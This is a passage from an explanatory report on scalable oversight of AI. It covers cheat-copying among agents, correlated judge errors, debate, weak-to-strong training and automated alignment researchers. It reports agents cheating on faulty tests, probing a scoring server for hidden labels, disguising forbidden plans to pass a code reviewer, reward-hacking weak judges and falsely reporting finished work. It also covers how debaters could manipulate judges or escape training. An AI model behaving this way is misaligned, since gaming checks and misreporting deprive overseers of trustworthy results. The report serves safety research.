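That contrast probably overstates the effect of the example. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, and teams working on those would be more likely both to have a cheat in the record and to cheat again. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave the same statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any cheat.

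Experiments with planted records isolate the effect better, because Vaid decided what each agent saw:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 in another study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

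An accepted cheat seems to show other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. The reviewer judged each submission well but did not stop the team from learning from the ones it had rejected.

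Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let agents see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

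The agents' weights never changed, so they influenced each other through shared text rather than training. But if developers trained on the accepted submissions, they would reward the cheating. Vaid did not test agents that grade work, but judges that can read one another's verdicts might influence each other in a similar way, which is a good reason to collect their verdicts separately.

### What reduces shared errors

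Using judges from different model families is the easiest remedy, but it achieves little on its own. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, it lowered the correlation between one kind of probe's errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly. In the example of the two checkers, the same reduction in correlation would lower their joint misses from 6.3% to 5.1%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring how much specific judges' errors overlap is more useful than choosing judges by family. Debate between models has the same problem if the debaters share a misconception.

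Correct reference answers help much more, because they give the judge information it lacks. They also bring back some of the human work that AI judges were supposed to remove. Each question and solution in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set took about an hour to write, clean and verify. Having a person check a model's draft answer may take less time, and their results suggest that it works nearly as well. Neither option is available for unsolved research problems.

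For agents that share their work, Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before it is accepted. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record listed it as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

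Human spot checks can find errors that every judge shares, provided that people can recognise them. Checking where judges disagree or seem unsure is an efficient way to find mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues selected the tenth of jointly accepted claims that the probes were least confident about, 23% were false, compared with 10% of claims overall. But the language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident, and checks aimed at disagreement or uncertainty would miss those errors.

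Some of the checks therefore have to be random. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 measures that rate to within about 2 percentage points, whether the judges have accepted ten thousand answers or ten million. The sample shows how far to trust the judges, but it misses nearly all the individual mistakes.

AI verdicts can partly replace the human checks needed to measure a model's performance. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human-checked answers without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge, and the savings in the paper's experiments were smaller.

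## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge

A judge that cannot answer a question may still be able to follow an argument about it. Written critiques help human raters in this way, but a critic can also invent flaws, with nobody to rebut them. In a debate, two models answer each other's arguments in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Supporters hope that exposing a false claim will be easier than defending it.

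### How a debate narrows a question

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model state their answers to the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most useful true information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The debates are needed only during training, and afterwards a user can ask the model for an answer directly.

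The judge does not have to examine all the evidence, because the debaters steer towards the point on which they disagree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16. There are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge does not want to test every number. Alice has to break her claim into parts, and Bob picks the part he disputes:

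1. Alice says there are 4 primes from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15, since her figures must add up to 7. Bob disputes the 3.
2. She says there is 1 from 8 to 11 and there are 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
3. She says there is 1 in the pair 12 and 13, and 1 in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second pair.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice had to put the extra prime somewhere, though she could have chosen a different place. If she had said 6 and told the truth at every step, Bob would have had no false claim to pick. The debate gets longer only slowly as the range of numbers grows. A claim about all the numbers below 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 splits, and the judge still only has to do some addition and test one number.

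In theory, debate greatly extends the range of problems a limited judge can decide. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm H that reads a question q. If it can only check a proposed answer x, training can reach problems of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is an answer the judge accepts. If Bob may raise an objection y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is an answer the judge accepts whatever Bob objects. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because the proof assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power.

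"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a dishonest one chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, so much of the benefit came from making it commit to one answer.

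### What debate assumes

The example of counting primes is unusually favourable to debate. The count divides exactly into smaller counts, the judge can check the last step, and Bob always knows which half is false. Many real questions depend on several pieces of weak evidence, and checking a single step can't settle them. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure this works in general.

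People may also reject a true argument because it conflicts with what they already believe. Debaters need to be about equally strong, or the better one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides helps, but training could still alternate between honesty and lying. Two honest debaters might get worse at refuting lies for lack of practice, and lying would then become a winning strategy again.

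The assumption that has caused the most trouble is that Bob can find the flaw. Irving described the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. While he was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could find. When asked where the mistake was, the honest debater could say only that there must be one somewhere. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

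In the prime debate, if Bob suspects that 7 is too high but has to guess which half is false at each step, he reaches the number 15 in only one debate out of 16. With 40 splits, he would almost never find the false number, and Alice would win with a wrong count. Researchers have designed variants of debate to reduce this risk, including one in which the second debater estimates how likely each claim is, but Irving says there is still no good solution.

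### Experiments with debaters that do not learn

Researchers cannot yet test debate on models far more capable than people, so many experiments have used judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read in full. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They also gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so a judge confused by a debate could express uncertainty, which is less dangerous than being confidently wrong.

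Khan and colleagues (2024) got similar results with language models on both sides. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a hidden text, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text, so some of it probably came from the debaters finding the relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge can usually see everything it needs. Debate had only a small advantage over consultancy on these tasks and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

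*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tries to explain when debate helps in this second kind of setting. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a critic based on the same strong model also decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view, whereas in consultancy only the proposer spoke. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, a requirement that had made consultancy look worse in some earlier studies.

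The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The last column shows how many points higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
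| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The second and third results are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, since it is almost the same in the first two pairs and only the first benefited.

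Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. For example, a critic might offer an input that makes a program fail, which the judge can then work through. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judges checked the solution far less often and summarised the objection as if it were testimony.

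Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. False positive rates fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This matters for training, where false positives do the most harm. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

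### Human judges and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote a true and a false statement on ten aspects of each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges answered before and after the debate. About half of them began with a false belief about the subject as a whole.

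People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But that group started lower, and its final accuracy was only about 9 points above the other group's. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, or about 100 in each, and a 9-point difference between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The result is encouraging, but 57.6% is a poor score when guessing would give 50%.

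Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different aspect of the same subject after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the correction carried over, but the change was not statistically significant. A weighted vote among several people did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had a less predictable effect on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the second change narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had fewer mistakes for debate to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy, as one might expect when judges share errors. When similar judges discussed a case, correct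 minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones. In more varied groups, incorrect minorities gave way more often.

### Training models to debate

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and even if it helps little at first, it might help more once a model has started to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They hid the correct answers from the training process and used them only for measurement.

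Alice, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a problem. Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticised the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. Training updated the shared model on both roles. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another with the answer key.

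Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. Adding a critic kept the verdicts about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The stability matters more than the two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the debate run also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower training could account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

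All three models ended up better at the problems than their judge, which solved 66.7% of them on its own. A weak judge can therefore train a stronger model, at least for a while. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model exploited it sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique offset this effect.

The result depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add some such restriction. However, a word limit could also stop Bob from explaining a real but complicated flaw, which is what debate is supposed to bring out.

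Wells and colleagues (2026) got results that fit that warning. They trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and also saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to win with false objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the model, which could already solve most of them, and that Wells and colleagues therefore weakened it artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. That may be right, but the two experiments differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause.

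In both, a program could have checked the final answers. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works as well on a business plan or a research proposal, where a judge has to weigh arguments that calculation can't settle.

### Critiques of critiques

In a related proposal, recursive critique, a model criticises an answer that a person cannot judge. If the person cannot judge that critique either, another model criticises the critique, and so on. The proposal rests on the hypotheses that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, just as checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and that this remains true at every further level. The meta-verifier that graded reports of faults in proofs is an example with one extra level.

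Supporters of recursive critique have tested it with people alone, with people and models together, and with models alone, and they consider it promising. But the second hypothesis is much stronger than the first. Each level gives the judge a smaller question but can also lose relevant information. Suppose the first critic notices the real flaw in half of all wrong answers. A second critic that only checks whether the reported flaws are genuine can remove false alarms, but it cannot find the flaws the first one missed.

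Experiments on debate suggest that, with current models, extra rounds of argument soon stop helping. Elasky and colleagues found that removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. An answer and one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, and cost less. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that one rebuttal helped when the judge was especially weak. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. He therefore thinks current experiments provide little evidence about far more capable systems, which would not have this problem.

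### As the capability difference grows

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight works as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the system it supervises. Their four test games, according to Elasky and colleagues, were debate, the party game mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They rated players on a scale like the one used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. At a given rating difference, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

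In nested oversight, each system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Dividing a large gap in ability into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds places to fail. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time. Eight smaller steps that each succeed 95% of the time give about the same result. Halving the size of the steps therefore helps only if it cuts the failure rate of each step by more than about half.

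The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a judge less to examine. A debater can still explain its answer, but the explanation may not match how it reached that answer.

### Can any of this work far above human ability?

In August 2026, Irving argued about scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records their 90-minute discussion at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

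Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a sufficiently capable AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone. A debater that capable might win by manipulating the judge, which would make the verdict worthless as a training signal. It could also break into the software that runs the debate and arrange for both sides to win, so neither would have a reason to expose the other.

Irving and colleagues had considered both possibilities in 2018. They proposed keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take many of them, and relying on Bob to win by revealing what Alice was doing. They were not fully satisfied with this defence. It works as long as at least one debater wants to win within the rules, and a single successful attack could free a misaligned system from its training altogether.

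Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that no current method definitely works at scale, and that the right time to slow AI development has already passed. He expects an abrupt change as models move beyond human ability, because all the evidence so far comes from systems trained on tasks that people can still largely understand. He gave the example of Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, which had learned not to say racist things when answering factual questions but would write racist poems after some training on poetry.

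Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore seems to be more about whether research can succeed than about whether current methods are good enough. Irving hopes to find the obstacles in advance by writing mathematical models of debate between superhuman systems and designing small experiments that reproduce a specific failure. Resolution could then show AI companies which training methods fail such tests and which pass. The problem of obfuscated arguments is an encouraging precedent because experiments with people revealed it years before any model could exploit it, although it remains unsolved.

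Developers also have to train weaker models before stronger ones, so each model has to help supervise a stronger one. Irving says a perfectly aligned superintelligence could supervise the training of all the weaker models, but developers don't have one yet.

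## Weak supervisors, strong students and automated alignment researchers

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts before anyone trains on them. In weak-to-strong supervision, an experiment OpenAI introduced in 2023, researchers train a stronger model on the flawed verdicts as they are and hope it learns the task without learning the mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic gave the same problem to a team of AI agents, which did far better than two of the company's researchers. A program could score the agents' methods, but much of the research needed to make AI systems safe can't be scored this way.

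### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they put a small model in the person's place. For each task, the researchers:

1. trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included;
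2. trained a much larger model on these weak labels;
3. trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels but 75% after training on weak ones. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. The measure is unreliable when the two models are close in ability. If the strong model scored only 62% with correct labels, one extra point of accuracy after training on weak labels would add 0.5 to the PGR.

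A strong model could learn to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped it would outperform the supervisor, because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code can probably judge to some extent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to draw out that ability, and imperfect labels may be good enough.

The strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely between tasks. On 22 language classification tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest strong models. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 0.1. This last result matters most for RLHF, which relies on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded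 that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Training longer on weak labels can make the strong model less accurate. A model that fits the weak labels perfectly copies every mistake in them, so its PGR is zero. On the reward-modelling task, when the two models differed greatly in size, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the strong model for too long, based on a theoretical analysis that traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective.

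One remedy rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Rewarding confidence alone has made models collapse in long training runs, but this method also trained the strong model on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models of increasing size, each trained on labels from the one before. This helped with chess, made little difference on the language tasks and didn't improve reward modelling.

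### Where the comparison with people may fail

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and human supervision of future models that could make their results too optimistic. One is that a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, mistakes included, because language models have read an enormous amount of human writing. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and the larger ones copied fewer of them. The versions of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader suggest that the concern about future models is realistic.

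The strong models' pretraining data also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. Knowledge beyond human ability would not appear in human writing, so it may be harder to draw out. A small test with image models is somewhat reassuring, because the strong model did much better than its weak supervisor even though its pretraining used no classification labels.

Researchers cannot calculate PGR for a task where nobody knows the right answers, because the ceiling requires correct labels. They have to test a method on tasks with known answers and rely on it carrying over to tasks without them. Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward models' accuracy. They did not train a language model against these models, which is when reward hacking would appear.

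### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of AI agents working on this problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the results, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

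Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, choosing their own ideas and experiments. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a shared code store, and a server that scored its predictions without revealing the correct labels. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

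The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. These two were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and keep the best score, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck on that particular test.

Many of the successful methods relied heavily on the strong model's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, used the fact that a preference between two replies should not depend on their order. If the model gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give A the same chance when A comes second. One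 stage of the method adjusted the model, without using labels, to make its preferences confident and consistent across both orders.

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' PGR. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps also worsened their results, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

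To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied the best two to new datasets that required a model to judge mathematical solutions or computer programs. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. It depended on the strong model's unaided predictions, which were much weaker for code.

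A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced an improvement of only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The method estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, then combined that estimate with the strong model's own prediction. On the production data, that prediction was too weak a signal to correct many labels. The researchers tried only this method, with a simple way of eliciting the model's prediction, so the trial does not rule out better results. But it shows that a PGR near 1 on two small models is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a large one.

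### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised the PGR without finding a way for the strong model to learn from the weak supervisor, which was the purpose of the experiment. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer.

On the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Agents also learned to group programs by the model that wrote them, and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others.

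Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could learn the correct label for an example by changing only that prediction and seeing whether the PGR went up. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next round of models.

The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified those entries.

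Some of the tricks would have passed an ordinary test for overfitting. The mathematics and coding datasets came with separate, mostly harder test problems, but the patterns the agents exploited held there too. To spot the problem, someone had to look at both a method's score and how it worked.

### Why a single score suits automation

An agent with a reliable score does not need good judgement about which ideas to try, because it can test many of them with little effort and discard the ones that fail. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts may compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense experienced researchers have of what is likely to work.

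If ideas become easy to produce, judging them becomes the bottleneck. Somebody has to choose a score that reflects what matters, stop the agents from tampering with it, and decide whether a winning method is sound. This was still manageable in April. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect methods to become much harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results, and propose also training agents to make their work understandable.

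Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually convenient. It had a single objective score because the researchers held an answer key that the agents could not see. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could later help train agents to evaluate less clear-cut work, such as whether a research project is well planned. The methods would then have to work where no one can measure the PGR.

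### Ten alignment failures

In the follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

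share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They then combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which favours methods that make progress on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

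A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for each method before it ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before seeing the result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human proposal did not improve their results.

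This is weaker evidence of better ideas than it sounds, because the people never saw how their methods performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest score favours lucky ones. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but these compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage on deception at only 20%. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

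The generalisation results are more impressive. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge scores the conversation. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

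Some of these tests were closer to the training targets than others. The hidden benchmark for power-seeking used new games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection used a different setting in which the model had tools. Claude models also served as researcher, code reviewer, Petri auditor and judge. If they share blind spots, as language models often do, the audits could miss the same problems that the agents miss.

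### What the benchmarks left out

The researchers rejected any fix that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions, but this check could detect only large losses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study, reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

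Cheating was less common than in April, or at least less successful. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions. Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

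Finally, Chen and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

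The two models differed little in ability, however, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The agent also chose its solution using the same kind of audit that the researchers used for the final comparison. Reaching a similar score on ten failures does not make the model as safe overall as the released one. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning, and the agents could not work on failures too new or rare to have a benchmark.

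### Research that nobody can score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the main danger is in work that has no benchmark. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next one is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment has to be both reassuring and well calibrated.

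Two parts of that work are especially hard to check. The first is judging how a powerful model would behave in the real world from indirect tests, such as honesty tests or probes of its internal activity. Developers rely on these tests because they cannot put the model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. The second is combining many results whose errors may be related.

Agreement among studies, like agreement among AI judges, is weaker evidence when their errors are related. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Anyone who treated the errors as independent would be far too confident in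 the combined result, even if the uncertainty reported for each study were correct.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be harder to find, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tip off the model that it is being tested.
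- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors.
- Agents produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Arguments about very capable systems may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

All of this can happen without an agent sabotaging the research. Current models already overstate their work on tasks they cannot complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time.

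Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on later experiments to expose errors eventually, as most sciences can, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is most convincing for a model that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious harm. But many failures appear earlier and in milder forms, and the researchers accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

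Its claim that errors will be harder to spot in AI research than in human research is also a prediction, since nobody has measured the difference directly. But the parts of the claim that researchers have tested are fairly well supported. RLHF made wrong programs harder for raters to catch, and accurate models tend to share mistakes.

Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for this kind of work. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, but confirming that it has carried over requires a way to judge the harder task. The other is to break the work into smaller questions, as in debate. Some of those questions would still need difficult judgements, and no existing method satisfactorily combines answers that are uncertain and related. They suggest practising on finished research projects too recent for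 the agents to have seen in training. Another proposal is to hide errors in a collection of papers and see which ones reviewers find with AI assistance.

### Three kinds of alignment work

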